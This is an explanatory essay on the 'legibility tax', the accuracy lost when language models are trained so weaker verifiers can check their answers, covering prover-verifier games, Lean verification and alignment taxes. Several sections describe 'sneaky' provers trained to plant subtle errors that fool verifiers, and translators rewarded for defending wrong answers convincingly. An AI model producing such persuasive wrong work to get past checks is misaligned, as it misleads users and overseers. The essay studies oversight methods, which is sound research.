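# How much capability is lost when AI outputs are optimized for checkability

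## What does it mean for an answer to be checkable, and what can that cost?

An answer is checkable if someone who could not have worked it out can still tell whether it is right. This matters because large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, now solve problems that most of their users cannot, and a user who cannot redo the work needs some other reason to trust the result. One proposal is to train models to give answers that a weaker checker can verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). Their model was less accurate than one they had trained only for correct answers, a loss they called a legibility tax. For decades, engineers who prove software correct have similarly had to do extra work and sometimes accept slower programs.

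### Provers and verifiers

Suppose a friend says that a large, crowded picture contains a small blue plus sign. Searching the whole picture could take a long time, but if the friend gives coordinates, one look is enough to check the claim. The friend is the prover, who produces an answer and something to support it. The person who looks is the verifier, who decides whether to accept the answer. The verifier does not have to trust the friend, because if the picture has no plus sign, there won't be one at any coordinates the friend gives.

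In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks on this task. They rewarded the verifier for correct answers and the prover for "yes" answers, correct or not. The networks learned to use coordinates without being instructed to. If the picture contained a plus, the prover sent its location. Otherwise, it sent the location of the most plus-like patch, which the verifier rejected.

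Checkability requires both completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the verifier accepts correct answers when the prover supports them properly. Soundness means that no prover can get the verifier to accept a wrong answer, whatever strategy it uses. Either condition is easy to meet alone, since a verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound.

Researchers disagree about whether a wrong answer is itself a failure of checkability, which affects how they measure the capability lost. Kirchner and colleagues call a prover complete only if its answers are always correct and the verifier accepts them, so a wrong answer counts as a failure. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) requires only that the verifier accept correct answers. Under this definition, a model could get a third of its problems wrong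 and still be perfectly checkable, provided the verifier rejected those wrong answers. This definition is better for measuring how much capability is lost to checkability, because it keeps checkability separate from accuracy.

When the prover and verifier are both neural networks, neither condition holds exactly. Kirchner and colleagues settled for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that accepts most of its correct solutions and rarely accepts incorrect ones from a hostile prover with limited training. This kind of soundness is established only for the attacks that have been tried, and a stronger attack might fool the verifier.

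### Formal verification

Some verifiers come much closer to the ideal. In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do.

Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, give an example small enough to follow completely. (Lean is a language for writing programs, statements about programs, and proofs of those statements.) Their program encrypts a single bit, a 0 or a 1, with a key that is also a single bit. If message and key are the same, the output is 0; if they differ, it is 1. Call this program *enc*. The specification is that encrypting twice with the same key gives back the original message:

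for every message *m* and every key *k*, enc(enc(*m*, *k*), *k*) = *m*.

There are only four cases, and the proof goes through them.

| Message | Key | Encrypted once | Encrypted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column matches the first in every row, as the specification requires. In Lean, the proof is a single line that amounts to "split on the message, split on the key, compute". Lean expands that line into a complete logical argument and passes it to a proof checker called the kernel, which accepts the argument only if every step follows from the rules.

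For one bit, this is no better than running four tests. But a 128-bit message with a 128-bit key allows about 10<sup>77</sup> combinations, far too many to test. Each position in the message behaves like the one-bit program, so the same four cases, applied to an arbitrary position, prove the result for messages of any length. Freer and Subramanian's proof of the general version is only slightly longer than the one-bit proof.

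The example also shows the limit of the guarantee. A program that ignores the key and returns the message unchanged would meet the specification, because running it twice gives back the original message. The kernel would accept the proof even though the program encrypts nothing, because the specification doesn't require secrecy. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann expects that once machines write the proofs, the main difficulty will be making sure that the proved properties are the ones people cared about. He thinks it hardly matters that language models produce nonsense, since the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again.

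Even the kernel is software and can have bugs. Lean's main kernel is about 8,000 lines long, short enough for people to audit. Still, *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spate of bugs that turned up in it and in other proof checkers during 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Lean's developers respond by running several independently written checkers on the same proof, and lately by proving the checkers themselves correct.

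### Why checking is cheap and finding is not

A proof checker tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, so its work grows roughly with the length of the proof. Finding a proof also requires choosing the steps. If a proof takes 20 steps and ten moves are possible at each, the checker examines 20 steps, while a blind search might have to try 10<sup>20</sup> sequences. Mathematicians and trained models search far from blindly, but no method works every time. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) recounts that the mathematician David Hilbert hoped for a mechanical procedure that would settle every mathematical statement, and that Gödel, Church and Turing showed that none exists.

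The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed, illustrates how much longer it can take to produce a proof than to check it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. It came from months of repeated, expert-guided work with the AI model Claude, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), which draws on reporting by *Quanta Magazine*. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the entire proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds.

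That half-hour is a little misleading as a measure of the work, because checking is quick only once somebody has written out every step in a form that a simple program can follow. Writing out the steps can take a lot of work even when the theorem is already known. Freer and Subramanian describe a project to put de Finetti's theorem, a standard result in probability, into Lean by three different routes. It took more than 43,000 lines, and most of the effort went into background theory that Lean's library did not yet contain.

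### Checkable, legible, explanatory

The day after Alpöge's release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. A week later, Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) described it as basically incomprehensible. Both descriptions are accurate. A machine can check the proof about as well as anything can be checked, but the proof is close to useless for a person who wants to follow the argument.

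The Riemann proof lacks legibility, which is how easily a human reader can tell whether a solution is correct. Legibility depends on the reader and how much time they have. Kirchner and colleagues measured it by giving people 45 seconds per solution and counting how often they judged correctly. They trained their prover against a small language model, hoping that people could read whatever the small model could check. The Riemann proof shows that a checkable solution isn't automatically legible, but its verifier was a logic checker with no time limit, and a small language model may be more like a hurried human.

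A readable proof printed beside a machine-checked one may not match it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. It finds that the machine-checked proof, written in Lean, does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying text. Lean's check therefore does not show that the written argument is correct.

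Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explainability, which means giving an account of the model's actual reasoning, whether that reasoning was right or wrong. They compare legible solutions to the written opinions that courts publish. They don't say so, but an opinion can justify a ruling soundly even if the judge had decided on other grounds before writing it. Similarly, a model might guess or remember an answer and then write a flawless derivation. That derivation would be legible and checkable, but it would misrepresent how the model reached the answer. A faithful record of a model's reasoning, on the other hand, may be hard to follow and end in a mistake.

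Mathematicians have a related distinction that is easy to confuse with this one. Miller notes in *Communicating and trusting proofs* that proofs serve both to explain why a theorem holds and to certify that it does. But the explanation is about mathematics and need not reveal anything about the person or program that found the proof, so even a proof that explains a theorem very well can leave an overseer ignorant of how a model reasons.

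### Three alignment taxes

The phrase "legibility tax" comes from the broader idea of an alignment tax, which is any disadvantage of making an AI system do what people intend, compared with building it without that effort. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separates these taxes by where they fall.

A development tax is the expense of the work itself: researchers, computing time, and people paid to give feedback. Leike's rough guess is that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. He thinks most of this expense does not depend on the model's size. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having one fit to release. For GPT-3 the delay was about nine months, and Leike reckoned that OpenAI could later cut it to three by reusing data and code.

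A performance tax is the ability a model loses when it is aligned. If the original model scores *Z* on a task and the aligned one scores *Z′*, the tax is *Z* − *Z′*. The tax is negative when the aligned model does better. For example, people preferred a small InstructGPT model's answers to ordinary prompts over those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

Leike proposes measuring the tax in extra computing, because benchmark points are an awkward unit. If the aligned model needs *T*% more computing per use to get from *Z′* back to *Z*, the tax is *T*%. The simplest way to use extra computing is best-of-*n*, which means generating *n* answers and keeping the best one. A model that always needs best-of-2 to catch up uses twice as much computing as the original, so its tax is 100%.

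Leike's other example is a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks. He multiplies 4 by 10% and gets 40%. This does not match his first example, where he counted only the one extra answer; by the 40% method, best-of-2 on every task would come to 200%. Counting only extra answers, a model that needs best-of-*n* on a fraction *f* of its tasks pays

*T* = *f* × (*n* − 1),

which gives 10% × 3 = 30%. The figure of 40% would be right if the model first gave one answer, discarded it, and then generated four fresh ones.

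A more serious limitation of the measure is that the same drop in accuracy can correspond to very different amounts of computing. Suppose a model falls from 91% to 70%. If it has a 70% chance on every problem, independently on each attempt, then at least one of two attempts succeeds in 1 − 0.3² = 91% of cases. Recovering the lost accuracy therefore doubles the computing, which is a tax of 100%. If the model instead always solves only the same 70% of problems, more attempts never help and the tax has no upper limit. Real models lie somewhere between. The calculation also assumes that a verifier can pick out the right answer from the attempts. Working out the tax in Leike's sense therefore requires knowing how accuracy rises with repeated attempts, as well as how far it fell.

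How much tax is tolerable depends on the use. Leike thinks even a 10% tax might be too high for a company whose customers can easily switch to a competitor, but he would accept a much higher one for AI systems that do alignment research.

### Effort overhead and performance overhead

For software, two quantities cover most of what Leike's three do. Effort overhead is the extra work needed to produce a checkable result rather than an unchecked one, and it includes his development tax and much of his delay. Performance overhead is how much slower or less capable the checkable result is. People who write about "the cost of verification" often mean only one of these, though the two behave differently.

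The work of proving a program correct is mostly done once. If a proof doubles the work of writing a program, that extra work stays the same however many people run the program, at least until someone changes the code. A 10% slowdown, by contrast, affects every user on every run. The proof itself doesn't slow the program, because the computer checks it before the program runs. Verified programs lose speed when programmers choose simpler designs to keep the proofs manageable.

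That means engineers can often trade one overhead for the other. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, describes how to write a slow program that is obviously correct, use it as the specification, then write a fast program and prove that the two always give the same result. His colleague Kim Morrison had an AI agent do this with zlib, a widely used compression library. The agent wrote a clean version in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for anything under a gigabyte. In February 2026 work was still under way on a faster version and the proof that it was equivalent, so the speed takes extra effort.

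Amazon's Cedar, a system that decides who may access what, avoids trading speed for checkability by proving properties of a model of its production code, not of the code itself. According to Freer and Subramanian, the production code is 15,700 lines, the model is 1,700 lines of Lean, and the proofs about the model are 5,700 lines. Each night, a hundred million automated tests compare the production code with the model. Customers get the speed of ordinary code, but only testing connects that code to the proof.

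De Moura expects AI to make verified software as easy to produce as any other, so he considers it outdated to see verification as a burden on development. If he is right, performance overhead should shrink too, because engineers could produce more of the proofs that fast designs need. Some overhead would remain where nobody can find a proof for the fast design.

The legibility tax that Kirchner and colleagues reported is a performance overhead, because their model was less accurate whenever it was used, regardless of how much effort its training took. With language models, unlike software, the work of supporting answers also recurs with use. One proof about a compression program covers every file compressed with it, but each answer from a language model needs its own justification.

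## How much accuracy did a model lose when it was trained to be checkable?

The model lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on school mathematics. When Kirchner and colleagues trained it only to get the right answer, it solved roughly 80% of the problems. When they also rewarded it for convincing a weaker verifier, it solved roughly 60%. These percentages come from Kim and Lee, because the original paper shows the accuracies only on a chart. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), adds that the checkable model gained half as much accuracy as the one trained only for correctness, which implies that the starting model solved about 40%.

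Some of those 20 points may have been lost because the model was trained to be checkable, and some because of choices specific to this experiment. Separating the two effects requires examining the training closely.

### Where the game came from

The method adapts the game of Anil and colleagues, in which the prover always argues for "yes". Much of their paper is about who should commit to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, knowing that the verifier will respond as well as it can, it does best by sending messages that carry no information about the answer, because any information would help the verifier say "no" when "no" is right. If the verifier commits first, before it sees the problem, its best choice is a rule that accepts good proofs and rejects bad ones, because the prover will then supply good proofs wherever they exist. Anil and colleagues proved that every equilibrium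 of this second version has a complete and sound rule, provided such a rule exists.

They also showed why the prover has to be hostile some of the time. After training a verifier on the plus-sign task, they froze it and kept optimizing the prover's messages against it. At least 99% of the verifier's "yes" verdicts were still correct. When they repeated the attack on a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover, none of its "yes" verdicts were correct.

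None of this could reveal a legibility tax, because the verifier gave the answer, not the prover. In Kirchner and colleagues' setup, the prover works out the answer to a word problem and writes the solution that the verifier will judge.

### One round of training

Both models came from the GPT-4 family, but the prover's initial training used about a thousand times as much computing as the verifier's. Each had a little extra training on mathematical text, including derivations written by people. The problems were grade-school word problems from a collection called GSM, plus 100,000 similar ones that ChatGPT generated. Kirchner and colleagues split the problems in half, so that the prover and verifier never trained on the same one.

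A round begins with the verifier. It sees solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones, and learns to give the correct ones higher scores. Training works on pairs of solutions to the same problem. If the correct solution scores *V*<sub>c</sub> and the incorrect one *V*<sub>i</sub>, the verifier's estimate that it has ranked them properly is

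1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*V*<sub>c</sub> − *V*<sub>i</sub>)</sup>),

and training pushes that number up. A lead of 2 gives 88% and a tie gives 50%. Only the difference counts, so a score means little until it is compared with other scores for the same problem.

Then the prover trains against the new verifier. The same prover plays both a helpful and a sneaky role, depending on its prompt. It earns reward for convincing solutions, which must be right in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one. In the sneaky role, it is prompted to include a subtle flaw as a "study aid" and is warned of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. The round ends when the sneaky role's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful role's right ones.

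Those wrong solutions go into the verifier's next training set, so the same trick is less likely to work again. Both models return to their starting weights at the beginning of every round, so any progress between rounds has to come from the examples the verifier has seen.

One of OpenAI's sample problems illustrates how the tricks changed. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, a sneaky solution found Shawna's age correctly but then stated that five times nine is 36. By round 3, the arithmetic was correct, but the solution multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. To catch this error, a reader has to go back to the question.

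### What the prover gets paid for

The reward that worked best has the name "signed relative convincingness". For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions, and the average verifier score is subtracted from each score. Call the result *s*. In the helpful role, the reward is:

- *s*, if the answer is right and *s* is above zero;
- −*s*, if the answer is wrong and *s* is above zero;
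- −1, if *s* is zero or below, whether the answer is right or wrong.

In the sneaky role, "right" and "wrong" change places. Take four helpful solutions with centred scores of 2, 0.5, −0.5 and −2:

| Centred score | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| −2 | −1 | −1 |

In the top row, a convincing right answer earns the most and a convincing wrong one loses the most, as one would hope. But in the middle rows, a wrong answer that scored 0.5 gets −0.5, while a right answer that scored −0.5 gets −1, so the wrong answer does better. And if all four answers are right, two of them still get −1.

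Kirchner and colleagues prove that their game leads to complete and sound play if, among other conditions, a right answer from the helpful role always gets a higher reward than a wrong one. They dropped that condition in training and put convincingness ahead of correctness because the training went better that way.

### How that could cost accuracy

What follows is an inference from the formula; the paper does not trace the lost accuracy to the reward. Suppose a type of solution has a chance *p* of being right and scores *s* above the average. Its expected reward is

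*p* × *s* − (1 − *p*) × *s* = (2*p* − 1) × *s*.

A solution that scores below average gets −1 whether or not it is correct. Suppose the prover has two methods for solving a problem. The first is right 90% of the time, but the small verifier can't follow it and scores it below average. The second is right 60% of the time and scores 0.5 above average (*s* = 0.5). The first method gets −1, while the second gets an expected (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.1, so training will favour the less accurate method. For any *s* below 1, the second method would get a higher reward even if it were never right.

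How much accuracy the prover loses depends on the verifier. If right answers nearly always score higher than wrong ones, the prover loses little by training to raise its score. It can lose more when a sound method is too hard for the verifier to check. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies of training with automatic checks, describes the general problem that a model learns whatever its verifier rewards, so the verifier's errors become part of the model's behaviour.

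Two other features of the set-up could have lowered accuracy for reasons largely unrelated to legibility. First, the prover spent half its training learning to produce wrong answers. Its helpful accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect this happened because the two roles share weights. Second, the prover started afresh every round and stopped once its sneaky role caught up with its helpful one, whereas the correctness-only model trained for up to 8,000 steps towards a single goal. Some of the 20 points may therefore reflect less training in giving correct answers, although Kirchner and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between rounds they stopped early and rounds they didn't.

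### What the models and the human judges scored

The correctness-only model was trained without a verifier; a program only compared its final answer with the known one. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions also grew longer as it began to solve each question in several ways. Later in training, the text became largely unintelligible, though the answers stayed correct. Near step 8,000, accuracy dropped sharply because solutions were reaching the maximum length.

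Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 people to judge solutions in their 45-second test of legibility. The judges could not use scratch paper or a calculator and received no feedback on their accuracy. Each saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, for at most four hours in total. The researchers dropped four judges who did no better than chance, which left 15,983 judgements.

| Model | Accuracy on school maths | Human judging |
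|---|---|---|
| Starting model | about 40% (inferred) | reliable |
| Trained to be checkable | about 60% | about as good as for the starting model |
| Trained for correctness only | about 80% | nearly twice as many errors |

OpenAI's error comparison is between the highly optimized solutions and less optimized ones. People also took longer to check solutions from the model trained only for correctness. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a user would most need to catch a mistake.

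From one round to the next, the checkable model's answers became more accurate, and judges assessed them faster and more accurately. By the last round, the model had gained about 20 points of accuracy, but its solutions were only as legible as the starting model's. The model trained only for correctness gained about 40 points, but its solutions became considerably less legible.

In Leike's unit, extra computing, the tax looks fairly modest at first. If the checkable model had a 60% chance on every problem, independently on each attempt, reaching 80% would take *n* attempts, where

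1 − 0.4<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.8.

That gives *n* ≈ 1.76, or about 76% more computation. But real attempts are far from independent. Kirchner and colleagues sampled 128 solutions per problem, and for around a third of the problems in each round, the solutions were either all right or all wrong. If each solution had an independent 60% chance of being right, that would almost never happen. Extra attempts don't help on problems the model always got wrong, so the true figure is higher than 76%, but the paper doesn't break down that third in enough detail to calculate how much higher.

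The same third is missing from the human results. The study used only problems that had both a right and a wrong solution, so the judges never saw any that a model always solved or always failed.

### Did the verifier become harder to fool?

Legible solutions are of little use for oversight if a prover can learn to produce wrong ones that look just as good. In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover always learned to do this eventually, but it needed more and more training steps. This increase could have been a side effect of the two roles sharing weights, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers solely to fool the verifier. These attackers also took longer in later rounds.

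Larger verifiers were much harder to fool. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attacker succeeded within 8,000 steps after the initial round. Verifiers with a thousandth could still be fooled until round 4. All the attackers learned by trial and error from the verifier's scores. Kirchner and colleagues say their tests are far from complete, and they did not try, for example, methods that read the verifier's weights directly.

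The sneaky solutions that got through became harder to fault. Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of each. The worst portion stayed bad, as it must if the answer is wrong, but the average portion improved, so the errors became fewer and more local.

### When the verifier is much weaker, or just as strong

Training went much the same way when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. It broke down outside that range, in different ways depending on whether the verifier had too little compute or too much.

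At one ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced a weak prover that wrote badly. In one solution to the question about Shawna's father, the prover repeatedly said it would define some useful concepts, moved on to sums of money, and concluded that "he" had paid 385 dollars. The prover learned to write strings of mathematical-sounding phrases, presumably because the verifier was too weak to tell them from a good solution.

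When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy stayed high, but the solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. They also say that poorly chosen settings might have caused both failures, since they tuned the training at only one verifier size.

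When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was strong but the solutions weren't legible, so this case doesn't show that a stronger verifier lets a model become legible without losing accuracy. Testing that would require comparing the prover's accuracy loss across the verifier sizes that do keep solutions legible, and for those the paper gives only curves that look alike.

### Two other rewards

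Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that never punishes right answers, as the main reward can. This reward, "correctness-gated convincingness", gives a helpful solution the verifier's score if its answer is right and −2 if it is wrong. Because −2 was lower than practically any score the verifier gave, every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, as the theory requires.

Training went worse under the gated reward than under the main reward. From round 1 to round 3, the sneaky prover needed fewer steps to fool the verifier, when it should have needed more. The likely reason is that the two roles drifted into different styles. Helpful solutions were mostly right and sneaky ones mostly wrong, so a verifier could do well by recognizing the style and ignoring the mathematics. To test this, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to tell helpful solutions from sneaky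 ones. It could do so easily throughout training under the gated reward, but under the main reward its accuracy fell to little better than chance by the last round.

The feature of the main reward that might have reduced accuracy also seems to have made the verifier rely on the mathematics, because it kept the two roles too similar in style to be told apart any other way. This is one reason to think that at least part of the accuracy loss is hard to avoid in this kind of game, though the gated version was not tuned thoroughly and nobody judged the legibility of its solutions.

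The remaining reward assigned the prover no role and gave it the verifier's score whether its solution was right or wrong. Training continued until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, and its output then went into the verifier's next training set. Kirchner and colleagues call this iterative Goodharting, after the idea that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. Over successive rounds, the prover's accuracy generally took longer to fall, and it peaked higher with larger verifiers. People, however, judged the solutions no more accurately in later rounds. On this evidence, a verifier can become harder to fool without the solutions becoming easier for people to check.

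### How far the figure can be trusted

That last result comes from a flawed pilot study. Ten people judged solutions with a one-minute limit and saw the rounds in order over a month, so any change between rounds could be due to practice or tiredness. The same pilot supplied the human results for the sneaky solutions and for the equal-sized verifier. The 75-person study behind the main comparison randomized its assignments, so it does not have this problem.

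The experiment used one dataset, which Kirchner and colleagues describe as relatively easy, with fairly standard solutions. The starting model had already seen some of the dataset's training problems. Both the verifier's training and the prover's reward depended on every problem having a known answer. Overseers will most want checkable answers to questions nobody has answered yet. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to such questions, but they trained on only one kind of problem and could not test this.

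They say their estimate of the accuracy loss may be "overly pessimistic", mainly because the prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. The verifier graded all of that text, so the prover had no private space for rough work. They suggest letting one model solve the problem and another write the explanation.

They also point out that they could have stopped the correctness-only training sooner, when the model was less accurate but easier to read. This affects how much benefit we credit to the checkability training more than how much accuracy we say it lost. If the correctness-only model's solutions had still been as clear as the starting model's when it reached 60% accuracy, stopping there would have given the same accuracy and legibility without the game, and the game's only benefit would have been a more robust verifier. Kirchner and colleagues showed judges the correctness-only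 model's solutions after 3,000 and 7,000 steps, but did not look for a checkpoint that matched the checkable model's accuracy.

### A second measurement

Kim and Lee repeated the training with small public models, using Llama-2-7b-chat (7 billion parameters) as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion) as the verifier. They too used school mathematics, and tested on 1,024 problems.

| Experiment | Start | Checkable | Correctness only | Share of the gain kept |
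|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | about 40% | about 60% | about 80% | half |
| Kim and Lee | 9.6% | 22.3% | 57.0% | 27% |

The loss is larger in Kim and Lee's experiment, at almost 35 points, and the checkable model kept only about a quarter of the gain. This is better evidence that a loss exists than of its size, because their setup differed from the original. To speed up training, they gave the sneaky prover the correct answer and rescaled the verifier's scores, and they also used a different learning algorithm. They stopped in round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. As in the original, the helpful prover's accuracy started to fall partway through training. They ran no human study, so it isn't known how much more legible the solutions became as accuracy fell.

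As of December 2026, there seems to be no published measurement of the accuracy loss on harder problems, such as competition mathematics or programming, or in games with more than one message. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), which generalizes the prover-verifier game, notes that Kirchner and colleagues trained only on the version Anil and colleagues introduced, where the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. If the verifier could send questions about a step it couldn't follow, it might accept a sound but unfamiliar method, and training would then be less likely to make the prover abandon that method.

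## Does the loss disappear when one model solves and another explains?

A language model does much of its reasoning in the text it writes, because each word becomes input for the next. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, the verifier graded this working too, so a step that helped the prover solve the problem could still lower its reward. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a second model should turn the finished working into a checkable solution. They also had a safety reason to leave the first model's working alone, since pressure on a model's reasoning might teach it to hide its intentions.

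The legibility tax may be an artefact of how the model was trained. If so, a solver with a separate translator should avoid it. Kim and Lee built such a pair, and it kept nearly all of the solver's accuracy. However, the translator copies the solver's answer, so the pair could lose little accuracy in the first place.

### A solver, a translator and a verifier

Kim and Lee first trained a solver for correct answers alone, then froze it. The translator reads a problem and the solver's working, then writes a new solution. Like the original prover, it has two roles. In the faithful role, it must argue convincingly for the solver's answer. In the sneaky role, it also sees the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. A verifier reads the problem and the translation, but not the solver's working, and estimates the chance that the answer is right.

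Kim and Lee started with the same models as in their repeat of the original game. The verifier was much smaller than the other two models but came from a newer family. Kim and Lee don't report how many problems it could solve alone. They used 16,000 school mathematics problems, half for the verifier and half for the other two models, and sampled 16 solutions from the solver for each problem. They then trained the translator and verifier against each other for eight rounds. In a preliminary run with an even smaller verifier (half a billion parameters), the translations became only slightly more legible.

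### What the theorem guarantees

Under Kim and Lee's definition, a wrong answer does not count against checkability if the verifier rejects it. They prove that when the verifier commits first, the players are in equilibrium if and only if the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts every correct translation and rejects every wrong solution.

If all of that holds, the players are in equilibrium, because none of them can do better by changing strategy. The verifier makes no mistakes, so it can't improve. The faithful translator's correct solutions already get the highest score, and rewording can't make a wrong one pass. The sneaky translator can't find a wrong solution that passes.

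Suppose some part of it fails. A verifier that rejects a correct translation could earn more reward by committing to perfect judgement. If some wrong solution would get past the verifier, the sneaky translator can raise its reward by switching to that solution. A translator that changes the solver's answer can always gain by changing it back, because every solution with the solver's answer earns more reward than every solution without it. In each case a player can gain by changing strategy, so the players were not in equilibrium.

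The proof assumes that a perfect verifier is possible and puts no limit on how it works. The verifier could solve every problem itself, compare its answer with the last line of the translation, and ignore the rest. With such a verifier, a translator that repeated the solver's text word for word would be in equilibrium too. So the theorem doesn't imply that translations become easier to check, and Kirchner and colleagues' theorem has the same gap. Any pressure towards legibility has to come from the limits of the actual verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* includes such a limit in its definition of a prover-verifier game by requiring that the verifier cannot solve the problem alone.

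### Keeping the answer by copying it

| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, ordinary game | 22.3% |

The solver and the translated version differ by about one problem. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the two accuracies could not have differed by more than 0.2 points, regardless of the explanations' quality. A program that pasted the solver's answer under nonsense text would have scored 57.0%. Keeping the answer was also easy, because the translator's prompt includes the answer and an instruction to end with it.

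The explaining model is meant to copy the solver's answer, and this protects accuracy. But the loss has disappeared only if the text above the answer is now easier to check, which accuracy figures don't measure.

The 22.3% doesn't isolate the effect of the split either. The single prover had to write its proof without doing any rough work first, which Kim and Lee name as another possible main cause of the loss. It also trained in the sneaky role half the time, which the solver never did. A fairer comparison would give a single prover a private scratchpad and show the verifier only the final text. If that prover also reached 57%, the second model would be unnecessary. Kim and Lee suggest adding such reasoning space in future work but did not test it.

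Using a second model to translate each solution also takes more computing. If the translation is as long as the original solution and the models are the same size, the computing roughly doubles, which is a tax of about 100% in the unit Leike proposed. Unlike the lost accuracy, the extra computing is avoidable, because users can skip the translation for answers they don't intend to check.

### What the translator does with a wrong answer

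The solver got 43% of the test problems wrong, and the translator has to argue for those answers too. What it learns to do with them depends on the reward. The verifier scores four translations of the same solution, and Kim and Lee rescale the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call the result *v′*. In the faithful role, the reward is:

- −2, if the translation changes the solver's answer;
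- −2, if it keeps the answer but *v′* is zero or below;
- *v′*, if it keeps the answer, *v′* is above zero and the solver was right;
- −*v′*, if it keeps the answer, *v′* is above zero and the solver was wrong.

Take four translations that all keep the solver's answer:

| *v′* | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
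| −0.2 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.4 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is wrong, the translation that scores just above average gets the highest reward. A translation that makes the error obvious would score low and get a reward of −2, and so would one that corrected the error. With only four translations, *v′* never reaches 2, so even the most convincing defence of a wrong answer gets a higher reward than a translation that exposes or fixes the mistake.

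The learning algorithm compares each reward with the average of the other three. For the wrong solution, this gives 0, +1.6, −0.8 and −0.8, from top to bottom. Training therefore makes the two least convincing translations rarer, although an overseer would most like to see those. Overall, training in this example still favours more convincing translations of the wrong solution, but less strongly than when the solver is right.

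This reward is milder than the one in the theorem, which always rises with the verifier's score. Under the theorem's reward, the faithful translator has the same task as the sneaky one on wrong answers, as Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof. If the reward were −*v′* for every faithful translation of a wrong solution, including those below average, the translator would gain by exposing errors, but it would first have to notice them, which is harder than rewriting.

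In the current setup, the verifier has to catch the solver's mistakes despite the translator's efforts. There is some sign that the verifier improved, since the sneaky role needed more training steps in the second round than in the first to find convincing wrong solutions. Kim and Lee do not report how often the final verifier accepts right and wrong translations.

### Are the translations easier to check?

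Kim and Lee judged legibility only from samples, without a human study, and observed that translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds. In one sample problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The solver calculated 126 for today and added 42 to get 168. The untrained translator was wordy but included the addition. By round 8, the translator gave only the 42, the 126 and the answer, 168. The sneaky translation from that round has the same two steps but ends with 126. To tell them apart, a reader has to notice that the question asks for a total and do the addition. The translator was prompted to explain every step, but after training against the verifier it omitted the addition.

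That is a single example, but broader evidence also suggests that brevity is a poor guide to how useful reasoning is to a weaker reader. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models. They showed weak models increasingly long openings of each piece and recorded how often the weak models then reached the right answer. Gemma-3-12B wrote an average of 686 words or word-pieces and ranked seventh for helping weak models, while OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 and ranked second.

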